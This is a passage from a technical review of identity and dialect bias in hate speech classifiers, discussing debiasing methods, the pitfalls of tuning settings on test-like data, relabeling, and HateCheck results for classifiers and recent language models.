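A later study does report accuracy on a set with this balance. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, argue that listed words are useful evidence when a classifier reads them in context and misleading when it reacts to the words alone. Their model has three branches, which process the whole text, the listed words alone, and a combination of the two. After training, they compute the model's output twice, once normally and once with only the listed-words branch responding to the text, and subtract the second from the first:

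debiased score = score from all branches − score from the listed words alone

This is a counterfactual calculation, since the second score estimates what the model would have predicted without seeing the context.

On the tweets, the method lowered RoBERTa's false positive rate on harmless identity terms from 10.24% to 3.75%, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 94.21% to 94.15%. But F1 on the tweets with these terms fell from 89.76 to 86.65. That corresponds to about 19 fewer false positives and 31 more missed toxic tweets, so this improvement too came partly from flagging fewer tweets.

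Their out-of-domain set has 6,000 of Dinan and colleagues' sentences, 600 of them toxic. It probably combines the 3,000 test sentences that Zhou and colleagues used with another 3,000, in which workers wrote the toxic messages without trying to fool a classifier. Here too, a classifier that flags nothing scores 90%, or 5,400 correct answers. A classifier's gain over 5,400 equals the number of toxic sentences it catches minus the number of harmless ones it flags.

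| Classifier | Accuracy | Correct answers beyond never flagging |
|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 90.00% | 0 |
| Plain BERT | 91.28% | 77 |
| Plain RoBERTa, smaller version | 92.19% | 131 |
| RoBERTa, larger version, with the counterfactual method | 92.33% | 140 |
| Perfect classifier | 100% | 600 |

An accuracy above 92% sounds high, but even the last of the three trained models achieved less than a quarter of the possible gain.

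Lu and colleagues report larger improvements in weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for toxic and harmless text according to each class's share of the test. They report 86.40 for the larger RoBERTa with the method. That can't be right if its accuracy is 92.33% and a tenth of the sentences are toxic, because weighted F1 would then be at least 90. An unweighted average of the two F1 scores wouldn't match either, because it would be at most 84. Until someone explains the figures, the gains in F1 are weak evidence that the method works better on unfamiliar text.

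### When the labels share the bias

All the in-domain results assume that the crowdworkers' labels are correct. In *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets*, Awal, Cao and colleagues (2020) found that more than 10% of the tweets in Founta's collection are retweets and that most of these have inconsistent labels. One tweet calling for trans boys to play trans characters is labeled "hate" in one copy and "normal" in another. Another tweet, in which the writer complains of being annoying, is labeled "normal" in one copy and "abusive" in another.

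Zhou and colleagues list the second tweet, which is labeled toxic, among three labeling errors in the test set. Their classifier trained on hard tweets classified it as harmless and was marked wrong, while the classifier trained on easy tweets matched the incorrect label. The same happened with the other two errors. A biased label can therefore make a correct prediction count as a mistake, though three chosen examples can't show how common this is. The classifier trained on hard tweets still had the best accuracy overall. Some of the tweets with swear words that the debiased classifiers failed to flag as toxic may also be harmless.

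Errors of this kind don't cancel out if they mostly affect one group. African American English is a variety of English common among African Americans, and some of its ordinary expressions contain words that outsiders find offensive. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give an example in which Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic.

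Sap and colleagues tested whether context changes such judgments. They had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets, five times each in each of three conditions. With no added information, 42.5% of ratings for tweets in African American English were a clear "yes" when workers were asked whether the tweet could offend anyone. The share was 33.1% when workers learned the tweet's probable dialect, and 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the writer's probable race. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, the experiment shows that a label partly depends on what annotators know about the writer, and the annotators of Founta's collection saw only the text.

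### Relabeling the training data

Zhou and colleagues therefore tried correcting labels instead of changing how the model learns from them. They reasoned that a tweet in African American English and its equivalent in white-aligned English should have the same label. They gave GPT-3, a large language model, four example translations and had it translate into white-aligned English the toxic training tweets that a dialect detector had classified as African American English. If a classifier labeled the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

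To test the result outside the labeled data, the researchers used 12,000 tweets whose authors had reported their race in a survey. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the researchers could not calculate accuracy and instead compared how often each classifier flagged tweets by white and African American authors. The table shows these rates beside the false positive rate on African American English in the original test set.

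| Training | False positives, African American English | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RoBERTa | 16.84 | 7.24 | 12.61 | 5.37 |
| Learned-Mixin against dialect bias | 16.07 | 7.50 | 12.55 | 5.06 |
| Random third | 16.67 | 8.28 | 13.24 | 4.96 |
| AFLite | 16.84 | 7.32 | 11.64 | 4.33 |
| Ambiguous tweets | 15.99 | 6.75 | 12.17 | 5.42 |
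| Hard tweets | 13.71 | 6.36 | 11.67 | 5.31 |
| Easy tweets | 19.46 | 8.46 | 16.30 | 7.83 |
| Relabeled data | 12.69 | 6.93 | 10.60 | 3.67 |

Relabeling gave the lowest false positive rate and the smallest gap. Most of the other methods barely changed the gap, and randomly discarding two thirds of the data narrowed it more than Learned-Mixin did. Training on hard tweets improved results on the in-domain test but left the gap almost unchanged, so the improvement on labeled tweets did not carry over to other authors.

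The gap measures unfair treatment only if both groups write toxic tweets equally often, which Zhou and colleagues assume. Sap and colleagues made a similar assumption in an earlier test on tweets from the same survey, and noted that checking it would require a deep understanding of social norms. The comparison between methods depends less on this assumption, because every classifier was tested on the same tweets, but it may depend on only a few of those tweets. African Americans were 9% of the survey's participants, so if they wrote a similar share of the sampled tweets, relabeling removed about 22 flags from roughly 1,100 tweets by African Americans.

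Relabeling also lowered F1 on the test set from 92.33 to 91.64. Zhou and colleagues argue that this score is not fully reliable because the test labels share the biases of the original training labels, so a model can score higher by reproducing them. In-domain accuracy has the same weakness. But biased test labels may not explain the whole drop in F1. The researchers disagreed with 16% of the relabelings they checked, so some of the new labels are probably wrong too.

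The researchers present relabeling as a proof of concept and warn against using it in practice. GPT-3 was probably trained on little African American English and sometimes produces toxic text itself, which could distort its translations. They recommend having people translate the tweets and having speakers of the dialect, or experts in it, label them.

The paper's conclusion that relabeling works better than debiasing is based on results for dialect. The paper doesn't report how the relabeled model treats the three word categories, and it notes that the translation approach can't simply be extended to identity terms. Swapping one identity term for another changes a sentence's meaning, whereas rewriting the sentence in another dialect is meant to preserve it.

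## Debiasing methods tuned on the kind of test that judges them

Most debiasing methods have adjustable settings, such as the strength α of the penalty in explanation regularization. Researchers usually train a model with each of several values and keep the value that scores best on a development set, which is labelled data reserved for such choices. If the development set resembles the out-of-domain test set, the chosen value will suit that test set, and the test score will overstate how well the method would work on unfamiliar text.

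On a newspaper test set like the one Kennedy and colleagues built, a rule that labels any text with one of their 25 listed words as non-hateful would score 100%, but it would miss every hateful post that contains one of those words. Tuning α on similar articles would push the model toward that rule.

Something similar happened in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. In VQA-CP, a standard test set for this task, the common answers to each type of question are roughly the ones that were rare in training. Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that most published methods exploited this reversal and that almost all had been tuned on the test set itself. A program that picked answers at random beat the best published results on some types of question.

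### Shortcuts in other language tasks

The clearest evidence about tuning comes from language inference and question answering. In language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In question answering, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. Models learn shortcuts in both tasks. Inference models, for example, tend to predict that one sentence implies another if the two share most of their words. The test set HANS exposes this shortcut with pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

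Identity-term bias has the same structure, since a feature that predicts the label in the training data is misleading elsewhere. The risks of tuning should therefore be similar, but the size of the effects may not be. Shared words alone are enough to classify almost 80% of the training examples in one collection of question pairs, while Kennedy and colleagues' 25 identity terms appear in only about a fifth of Stormfront posts. Weakening the shortcut may do less harm when it affects fewer examples. The test sets also differ, because a model can do well on newspaper articles by always giving the same answer, but not on HANS, which contains pairs with both kinds of answer.

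### One setting for every task

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, trained a small model and a large model together:

loss = error of the combined prediction + *w* × error of the small model

The second term encourages the small model to learn the simple patterns, which are often the shortcuts, and leaves the rest to the large model. Another constraint discourages the two models from learning the same patterns. After training, the researchers use only the large model.

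They chose *w* on development sets from the same distribution as the out-of-domain tests. They call this "not an ideal solution", because it lets some information about the test distribution into training. To limit the problem, they used *w* = 0.2 for every task. A single value can't be fitted to each test separately, so if it works on all of them, it is more likely to work on a new one.

With this setting, accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 57.7% to 68.4%, while in-domain accuracy fell from 77.0% to 74.0%. In language inference, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.0% to 64.4%, while in-domain accuracy fell from 84.3% to 83.3%. The HANS result is the most convincing because the team did not tune on HANS.

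Fixing the setting only partly addresses the objection. The team still needed out-of-domain examples to find 0.2, which was also the best value for VQA-CP and language inference, so tuning for each task would have given the same scores on those two. On the image recognition tasks, separate tuning added less than a point. The full method therefore doesn't seem to need a precisely chosen *w*.

A simplified version without the constraint was much more sensitive to *w*. It scored 59.1% on VQA-CP at *w* = 0.2 but 65.4% at its best value. The constraint thus appears to add 9.3 points when both versions use the same setting, but only 3.0 when each uses its best. Comparing methods at the same setting can favour the method that the setting suits.

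### Why debiasing costs in-domain accuracy

Learned-Mixin, which Zhou and colleagues applied to toxic tweets, weakens the training signal from examples that a simple biased model already gets right. So does product of experts, the same method with the weight *g* fixed at 1. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) found that a language inference model trained with product of experts lost in-domain accuracy largely on the examples the biased model gets right. The effect is similar to training on less data. Clark and colleagues point to another cause: the shortcut helps on in-domain data, so a model that stops using it loses some correct answers.

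Utama and colleagues tried to avoid the cost with confidence regularization, which keeps every example but teaches the model to be less certain about the easy ones. They first train an ordinary model, the teacher, and record the probability *pⱼ* that it gives to each label *j*. A biased model that sees only the shortcut features then gives the correct label a probability β. They use β to flatten the teacher's probabilities, and train the final model to reproduce the result:

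new probability of label *j* = *pⱼ*^(1 − β) / Σₖ *pₖ*^(1 − β)

Suppose the teacher assigns three labels probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. At β = 0, these stay the same. The first label's probability falls to 68% at β = 0.5 and to 40% at β = 0.9, which is close to an even split.

On HANS, the method raised accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1% without changing in-domain accuracy. Product of experts gained about as much on HANS but lost 1.6 points in-domain. The table gives accuracies for two other shortcuts. The "hard" inference examples are those that a model can't solve from the second sentence alone. The paraphrase task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and its out-of-domain pairs share most of their words.

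| Test | Plain BERT | Product of experts | Learned-Mixin | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, in-domain | 84.3 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Inference, hard examples | 76.8 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
| Paraphrase, in-domain, same meaning | 88.4 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| Paraphrase, in-domain, different meaning | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 91.5 |
| Paraphrase, out-of-domain, same meaning | 96.9 | 71.0 | 69.7 | 91.0 |
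| Paraphrase, out-of-domain, different meaning | 9.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 19.8 |

On language inference, confidence regularization avoided the in-domain loss but gained only half as much as product of experts on hard examples. On paraphrases, it lost some in-domain accuracy and still misjudged four in five of the out-of-domain pairs with different meanings. Utama and colleagues attribute the in-domain loss on paraphrases to the training data, where too few examples kept a clear label. β was above 0.8 for 53% of the paraphrase examples, compared with 12% in language inference.

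Hate speech data could cause the same trouble for a different reason. In Kennedy and colleagues' Gab training posts, 8.3% were hateful. A biased model given only identity terms would assign a harmless post without any such term a β of about 0.92 or more, because most posts are harmless. A teacher's confidence of 99% on that post would then fall to about 59%, while its confidence on hateful posts without identity terms would barely change. These figures come from arithmetic rather than an experiment. Training the biased model on equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts would reduce the problem.

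### Settings chosen for one bias and used for others

Confidence regularization has no numerical settings of its own. Utama and colleagues count this as an advantage because most out-of-domain data sets have no development set. But the method still requires someone to choose a biased model, and Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) found in *Think Twice* that it was highly sensitive to that choice. They also had to rescale the biased model's probabilities.

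They trained BERT on SQuAD, a question-answering collection, and applied three debiasing methods to one shortcut at a time. They chose the settings for Learned-Mixin and confidence regularization on a single shortcut, the assumption that the answer lies close to words from the question. The third method, resampling, has no such settings. It repeats the rarer kind of example until both kinds are equally common. The table shows the change in F1, averaged over three out-of-domain data sets. Without debiasing, the average F1 was 47.9.

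| Shortcut that the method targeted | Resampling | Learned-Mixin | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is near question words (used for tuning) | +0.6 | −1.3 | +2.8 |
| Answer is short | −2.7 | −8.0 | +2.4 |
| Answer resembles the question | −0.4 | −5.0 | +2.7 |
| Few names in the passage fit the question | +1.0 | −3.6 | +2.3 |
| Passage shares words with the question | +0.3 | −8.2 | +1.5 |
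| Position of the question's subject | −1.5 | −5.8 | +2.2 |

Both tuned methods did best on the shortcut used for tuning, and Mikula and colleagues conclude that a good configuration for one bias is often poor for another. The evidence is strong for Learned-Mixin, whose results on the other shortcuts were 2 to 7 points worse. The evidence is weaker for confidence regularization, where the best two results differ by 0.1 points and each comes from a single training run. Resampling, which was not tuned, also did fairly well on the tuning shortcut, so that shortcut may be easier to correct.

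The team had also used AdversarialQA, one of the three data sets, in choosing the settings. On that set, confidence regularization gained 1.4 points when it targeted the shortcut used for tuning and nothing when it targeted any of the other five. If identity terms behave similarly, an α chosen for false positives on "muslim" could be too weak or too strong for "gay".

The team also measured how much each model relied on a shortcut by comparing the share of SQuAD test questions it answered correctly when the shortcut works and when it doesn't. When confidence regularization targeted the tuning shortcut, the gap between these shares grew by 1.1 points even though out-of-domain F1 rose by 2.8. An out-of-domain score can therefore improve while the bias gets worse. One explanation is that the other data sets share the shortcut, since models trained on them relied on it too. Hate speech collections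 may have the same problem. If hateful posts mention Muslims unusually often on both Gab and Stormfront, a Gab-trained model that is more likely to label a post hateful when it contains "muslim" could do well on Stormfront because of its bias.

### Choosing settings on in-domain data

In *ER-Test*, researchers avoided out-of-domain tuning by choosing the settings for explanation regularization on in-domain development data. For movie reviews and language inference, people had marked the words that justified each training label, and the penalty pushed the model's importance scores toward those marks. The researchers compared 18 combinations of importance score and penalty on three kinds of out-of-domain test:

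- unseen data sets for the same task
- contrast sets, in which people edit real examples to change their meaning
- functional tests, which use templates to check a single ability, such as handling negation or typing errors

In-domain accuracy on short movie reviews was 94.2% without a penalty and between 93.8% and 94.9% with one. On long reviews from an unseen data set, accuracy rose from 89.8% to 96.7% with the best combination but fell to 74.7% with the worst. On contrast sets of film reviews, the share of cases in which a model got the original and every edited version right rose from 73.9% to as much as 81.8%. In language inference, F1 rose from 46.2 to as much as 55.3 on unseen data and by about three points in-domain. Results on functional tests were mixed, and models that did well on one ability often did badly on another.

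In-domain selection worked well on these two tasks. In language inference, the combination that scored highest on development data also scored highest of the 18 on unseen data. For movie reviews, the top combination on development data reached 95.5% on the unseen long reviews, well above the unpenalized model.

It would not have worked for identity-term bias. The table lists accuracy alongside the results for models trained on Stormfront, where four of the five penalties spread false positives less evenly across identity terms.

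| Penalty | In-domain accuracy | In-domain equality difference | Accuracy on Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.50 | 1.11 | 89.43 |
| Mean squared error | 89.46 | 2.18 | 88.19 |
| Mean absolute error | 89.59 | 1.39 | 88.07 |
| Huber loss | 89.50 | 1.90 | 87.77 |
| Cross-entropy | 89.42 | 1.87 | 88.99 |
| Order loss | 89.21 | 0.56 | 92.84 |

A developer who picked the penalty with the highest in-domain accuracy would choose mean absolute error, which increased the equality difference. Order loss, the only penalty that reduced it, had the lowest accuracy. The accuracies differ by less than half a point over three runs, so they are not a useful guide to bias. Order loss had higher accuracy on Gab, but the gain could come from flagging fewer posts. If about 9% of the posts were hateful, as in Jin and colleagues' Gab test set, a classifier that never flagged anything would be about 91% accurate.

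Choosing settings to reduce bias therefore requires some measurement of bias. Recent work on other tasks distinguishes debiasing methods partly by their access to such information. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) describes methods that use group labels only to select models and settings, and calls the case with no group labels at any stage more realistic and more difficult. In image recognition, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reports that three well-known methods that use such labels in their validation data reached 87% to 93% accuracy on the worst-served group. A new method without labels or retraining raised accuracy on that group from 46% to 64%. The older methods also retrained at least part of the model and used a larger network, so the labels explain only part of the difference.

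### A fair comparison

Suppose a team wants to compare explanation regularization with word removal on Gab posts, using newspaper articles as the bias test. It can choose the settings on held-out Gab posts. For instance, among the settings that keep recall within two points of the plain classifier's, it could pick the one with the lowest false positive rate on posts with identity terms. This uses information about the bias but none about newspaper text. The held-out set needs enough harmless posts with identity terms, because a choice based on 14 such posts would depend mostly on chance.

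Those posts can't also serve as the in-domain test. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) explains that bias in estimates of how treatments affect different groups looks artificially small on the data used to reduce it. The remedy, testing on a separate sample, applies equally to classifiers.

Each method should get the same number of tuning trials, including the plain classifier, whose decision threshold and class weights also affect false positives. Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, left all settings at their defaults to make their comparison fair, but defaults can suit one method better than another, as Clark and colleagues' shared *w* did. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, propose plotting performance against fairness for the whole range of settings and measuring the area under each method's curve,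 so that the comparison doesn't depend on selecting one setting. A website still has to pick one setting, so the team should publish both the curve and the result for the setting it chose beforehand.

Because newspaper accuracy varies so much between runs, the team should train each model several times and average the results, during tuning as well. Agrawal and colleagues repeated each of nine experiments on 100 splits of the data into training and test sets. None of their three debiasing methods worked consistently, and the same method could make the outcome on the same data fairer or less fair depending on the split. The in-domain and newspaper scores must also come from the same trained models. Teney and colleagues found that researchers in visual question answering usually retrained their models on more balanced data before measuring in-domain accuracy, which hid the losses.

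Finally, the team needs a second bias test that is built differently from the first and never used for tuning. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) does this for visual question answering with several test sets that each break a different shortcut, so a method fitted to one can't succeed on all of them. For the Gab comparison, a good second test would be template sentences, half of them toxic, with identity terms from outside the list of 25. Labeling every text with a listed word non-toxic would not help on this test. If regularization beat word removal on the articles but not on the templates, the team could claim an advantage on newspaper text with the listed words, but not a general reduction in identity-term bias.

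## Identical sentences about seven groups

Researchers can also use HateCheck, the test suite on which Perspective and SiftNinja scored 76.6% and 33.2%, to test whether a classifier treats groups differently. Most of its sentences exist in seven versions that differ only in the group they mention: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. The suite includes hateful and non-hateful sentences, so researchers can compare missed hate and false positives across the groups.

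### How Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck

Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations that work on online hate. They then designed 29 functional tests, each checking one ability. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain non-hateful sentences that resemble hate.

| Functional test | Example | Correct label |
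|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion | I hate GROUP | Hateful |
| Implicit insult | GROUP belong in a zoo | Hateful |
| Negated hateful statement | No GROUP deserves to die | Not hateful |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Statements like "GROUP are scum" are deeply hurtful | Not hateful |
| Abuse of an individual | You make me sick | Not hateful |

The suite defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. "You make me sick" is therefore abusive but not hateful.

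The team produced 3,901 cases, and five annotators checked each one. In 22 cases, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. The team deleted these cases and all others made from the same templates, 173 in total, which left 3,728. Deleting whole templates kept the remaining sentences the same for every group.

Besides the two commercial services, the team tested two BERT classifiers trained on tweets. They correctly labelled 75.5% and 65.5% of the hateful cases but only 36.0% and 48.5% of the non-hateful ones. Both wrongly flagged most sentences that quote hate to condemn it and most that negate a hateful statement. On the templates that all seven groups share, one made about twice as many errors on sentences about women as on those about other groups. The other mislabelled most sentences about disabled people, while Perspective was about 80% accurate for every group.

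### What identical wording rules out

A classifier may make more mistakes about one group because of the texts it is tested on. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, tested classifiers on sentences that GPT-3.5 had written about the same seven groups, and used GPT-4o to identify the emotion in each. One classifier, HateBERT, is a version of BERT with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities. It correctly labelled 91% of the harmless sentences with positive emotions but only 32% of those with negative ones. Love was a typical emotion in the harmless sentences about gay people, and sadness was typical in those about Black people. HateBERT could therefore make more mistakes about Black people just because of the sentences' tone.

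Raw error rates on HateCheck have a milder form of this problem. Of the 3,436 cases that mention a group, 2,947 come from 421 templates that all seven groups share. The other 489 are spread unevenly, with 130 about gay people and 42 about immigrants. The shared templates avoid the problem because only the group's name changes, as in Dixon and colleagues' templates, but HateCheck's are more varied.

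*Same Sentence, Different Construct* uses these templates to calculate each group's excess error, which is its error rate minus that of the other groups on identically worded sentences:

excess error of *g* = (1/*T*) Σₜ [*e*(*t*, *g*) − average of *e*(*t*, *h*) over the other groups *h*]

Here *T* is the number of templates, and *e*(*t*, *g*) is 1 if the classifier gets template *t* wrong for group *g* and 0 otherwise. The study calculates the figure separately for hateful and harmless templates. Suppose a test has three groups and four hateful templates.

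| Template | Women | Muslims | Immigrants | Women minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed | Caught | Caught | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2 | Missed | Caught | Missed | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 3 | Caught | Caught | Caught | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 4 | Missed | Missed | Missed | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The average of the last column is 1.5/4, so the excess error for women is 37.5 percentage points. The same calculation gives −37.5 for Muslims and zero for immigrants. These figures always add up to zero because each group is compared with the rest. Template 4 contributes nothing, although the classifier missed all three versions. A classifier that missed every hateful sentence would likewise have no excess error for any group, so excess error has to be read alongside the overall error rate.

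### Scores that depend on the group

Jin, Wanner and Koya compared scores instead of errors. They used 333 HateCheck templates with exactly seven versions each, leaving out those with slurs aimed at a particular group. They subtracted the median score of the seven versions from each sentence's score and averaged the results for each group. If a classifier gives "I hate immigrants" a score of 0.60 and the median for the seven versions is 0.70, that template contributes −0.10 to the figure for immigrants. The measure doesn't require a decision threshold or correct labels.

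All five classifiers gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to those about women and disabled people. ToxDect-roberta had the largest bias, scoring sentences about Black people an average of 33.9 points above the median on a scale from 0 to 100. Since this classifier gives almost every text a score near 0 or near 100, the average probably reflects a jump from one end of the scale to the other in about a third of the templates.

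Jin, Wanner and Koya found this surprising because they understood ToxDect-roberta, a model from Zhou and colleagues' experiments on toxic tweets, to have been trained to reduce bias. They describe it as the version trained on relabeled data. But its public description, Hugging Face's *Toxic language detection*, identifies it only as a large RoBERTa model trained on tweets and refers readers to Zhou and colleagues' paper, without specifying which of the paper's training methods produced it.

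Even if the model is the relabeled version, the result doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues. They changed labels to reduce bias against African American English, not bias involving identity terms. The 2024 study also didn't include the same model without relabeling, so it can't show whether relabeling increased or reduced the identity bias.

The size of the bias also depends on which groups are in the test. The table gives each classifier's recall on hateful sentences written by GPT-3.5. Llama Guard 3 is a safety classifier that Meta built from its Llama language model. The table includes a smaller (1B) and a larger (8B) version.

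| Classifier | Women | Trans people | Gay people | Black people | Disabled people | Muslims | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 59% | 78% | 87% | 86% | 61% | 85% | 76% |
| ToxDect-roberta | 25% | 35% | 81% | 96% | 23% | 97% | 36% |
| Perspective | 62% | 85% | 95% | 97% | 55% | 95% | 58% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79% | 83% | 97% | 94% | 76% | 95% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 83% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 93% | 99% | 79% |

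ToxDect-roberta missed most of the hate against four of the seven groups. If it behaved similarly on the templates, the median was usually a low score from one of those four groups, so the other three appeared to be scored too high. In a suite with four high-scoring groups and three low-scoring ones, the same model would appear to score the low groups too low. The gap between groups would be real in either case, but the sign of the bias would depend on whether most groups scored high or low.

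The sentences behind the recall figures differ across groups. GPT-3.5 often described women as needy or as terrible drivers, and Muslims as terrorists. The classifiers were less accurate when a stereotype was mild, so milder sentences may explain some of the missed hate against women. However, scores for women and disabled people were also lower on the identical templates, which suggests that the wording is not the whole explanation.

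The researchers subtracted each group's measured bias from the scores of sentences about that group, which has the same effect as giving each group its own decision threshold. Perspective's recall rose from 62% to 78% for women and from 55% to 75% for disabled people, but fell from 97% to 84% for Black people. The correction hardly changed ToxDect-roberta's results, because slightly raising a score that is near 0 doesn't take it over the threshold.

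### Missed hate against women in 2026

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four large language models on all of HateCheck in September 2026. Each model had to label each text as hateful or not and give a brief reason. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on hateful and non-hateful texts. The excess errors in the table come from the 421 shared templates, 325 hateful and 96 not. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

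| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess false negatives, women | Excess false positives, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −1.2 |
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | −0.3 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 1.4 |

The published counts imply that Hy4 missed 9% to 10% of the hateful sentences about women, compared with an average of 1% to 1.5% for the other groups. That gap is about 27 additional missed sentences out of HateCheck's 2,563 hateful cases, which lowers the success rate on hateful text by about one point. Without those misses, Hy4's balanced accuracy would have been about 96.4% instead of 95.9%. A classifier can therefore score high on a bias test set despite a large difference between groups. MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy but no clear gap for women, while DeepSeek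 had the highest and a gap of 4.4 points.

A test of only harmless sentences would not have revealed the problem. On the 96 harmless templates, DeepSeek produced no more false positives for women than for other groups, and Hy4 produced slightly fewer.

In the 2021 results, BERT had particular difficulty with HateCheck's hateful sentences about women, and Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024) found the same for GPT-3.5 in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*. But the 2026 results vary too much between models to show that every language model has this weakness.

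The models' explanations suggest one reason for the gap. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but caught versions about other groups. For example, it labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as not hateful and described it as personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. In 22 of the 30 templates, Hy4 described the hostility in the missed sentence as personal or denied that it targeted a protected group, but referred to the group's protected status when explaining its label for another version. The researchers found these 22 cases by searching for set phrases. A language model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at a label.

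Identical wording also doesn't guarantee identical meaning. One of the sentences about women that GLM missed was a threat to murder "that woman". "Woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to group membership. A reader could reasonably take only the second threat to be about the group. This might excuse some of the errors, but it doesn't excuse Hy4's failure to flag "Women are just so sickening", because that sentence is about women in general.

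The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly sampling templates at random, which treats each template as separate evidence. But 9 of Hy4's 32 missed sentences about women were spelling variations, and Hy4 tended to miss a sentence and its variants together. The 8.3-point gap therefore rests on fewer independent sentences than the total count, although this is unlikely to account for a gap that large.

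### Adding the definition to the prompt

The models might have missed hate against women because the prompt didn't specify which groups count as protected. To check this, the researchers added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt and repeated the test on the shared templates. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic.

The gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. Neither change was statistically significant, and both remaining gaps were clearly above zero. The study concludes that the definition left the gap unchanged, but this is too strong for DeepSeek, where the definition may have narrowed it. The number of templates in which DeepSeek missed the version about women but caught at least one other group's fell from 16 to 9, and the confidence interval includes reductions in the gap of up to 4.1 points.

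The definition made Hy4 worse on immigrants, raising its excess false negative rate from 2.9 to 6.7 points, a significant change. The definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and for some of the new errors, the reason given in Hy4's output was that immigrants were not on the list. HateCheck nevertheless labels abuse of immigrants as hateful, so these errors partly reflect a mismatch between its written definition and its labels.

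Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, found similarly mixed effects across four hate speech data sets, including HateCheck. Giving a model the data set's own definition changed up to 28% of the model's labels. Agreement with the data set improved significantly in 29% of the comparisons and fell significantly in another 29%. A developer who adds a definition to correct a bias therefore needs to retest each group.

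### False positives and reclaimed slurs

The gaps in false positives came mostly from the mix of sentences in HateCheck. Reclaimed slurs account for most of GLM's 10.4% false positive rate for Black people. On the 96 shared harmless templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points, or three to four sentences, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8 points.

False positives about gay people occurred mainly on reclaimed slurs and on harmless words that look like slurs, such as "queer" meaning "strange". HateCheck has 81 templates for reclaimed slurs and 30 for these other words, and neither kind of template can be repeated for all seven groups. A raw comparison of the groups therefore includes errors on sentences that have no equivalent for, say, immigrants.

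These errors still matter to people who use such words about themselves, because a website that deletes their posts silences them whether or not the classifier reacts to the group's ordinary name. The controlled comparison only separates this problem from cases where a classifier flags "We are a group of Muslims" but passes the same sentence about women.

The evidence that these models have little identity-term bias on harmless text is also weaker than the evidence about missed hate, because it comes from 96 templates instead of 325. A classifier whose true error rate was two percentage points too high would make only about two extra errors on 96 sentences, too few to distinguish from chance.

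### One suite, in English

HateCheck's sentences are short, artificial and unambiguous by design. Real posts contain irony, refer to earlier messages and often come with pictures. The size of a gap on HateCheck therefore can't be used to estimate how much hate against women a website would miss.

The suite's definition of hate also affects the scores. All four language models in the 2026 study mislabeled the same 26 cases, when fewer than three shared errors would be expected if the models erred independently. In 24 of these cases, the models flagged abuse of individuals or unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage". A website that bans all abuse might want those posts flagged. The 24 cases lower each model's balanced accuracy by about one point, roughly twice the effect of Hy4's gap for women, so overall accuracy is more sensitive to this disagreement about definitions than to a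 serious difference between groups.

Training on the suite can also make its scores misleading. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, trained classifiers on some of the suite's functional tests. The classifiers improved mostly on closely related tests and did worse on ordinary hate speech data. HateCheck has been public for years, so developers may have included it in a language model's training data, even by accident. This could raise the model's overall score, but it wouldn't readily explain why a model misses sentences about women and catches the same sentences about other groups.

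*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten other languages. It leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Omitting them removes a source of uneven comparisons between groups, but the suite then can't detect the errors that caused most of the false positive gaps in English.

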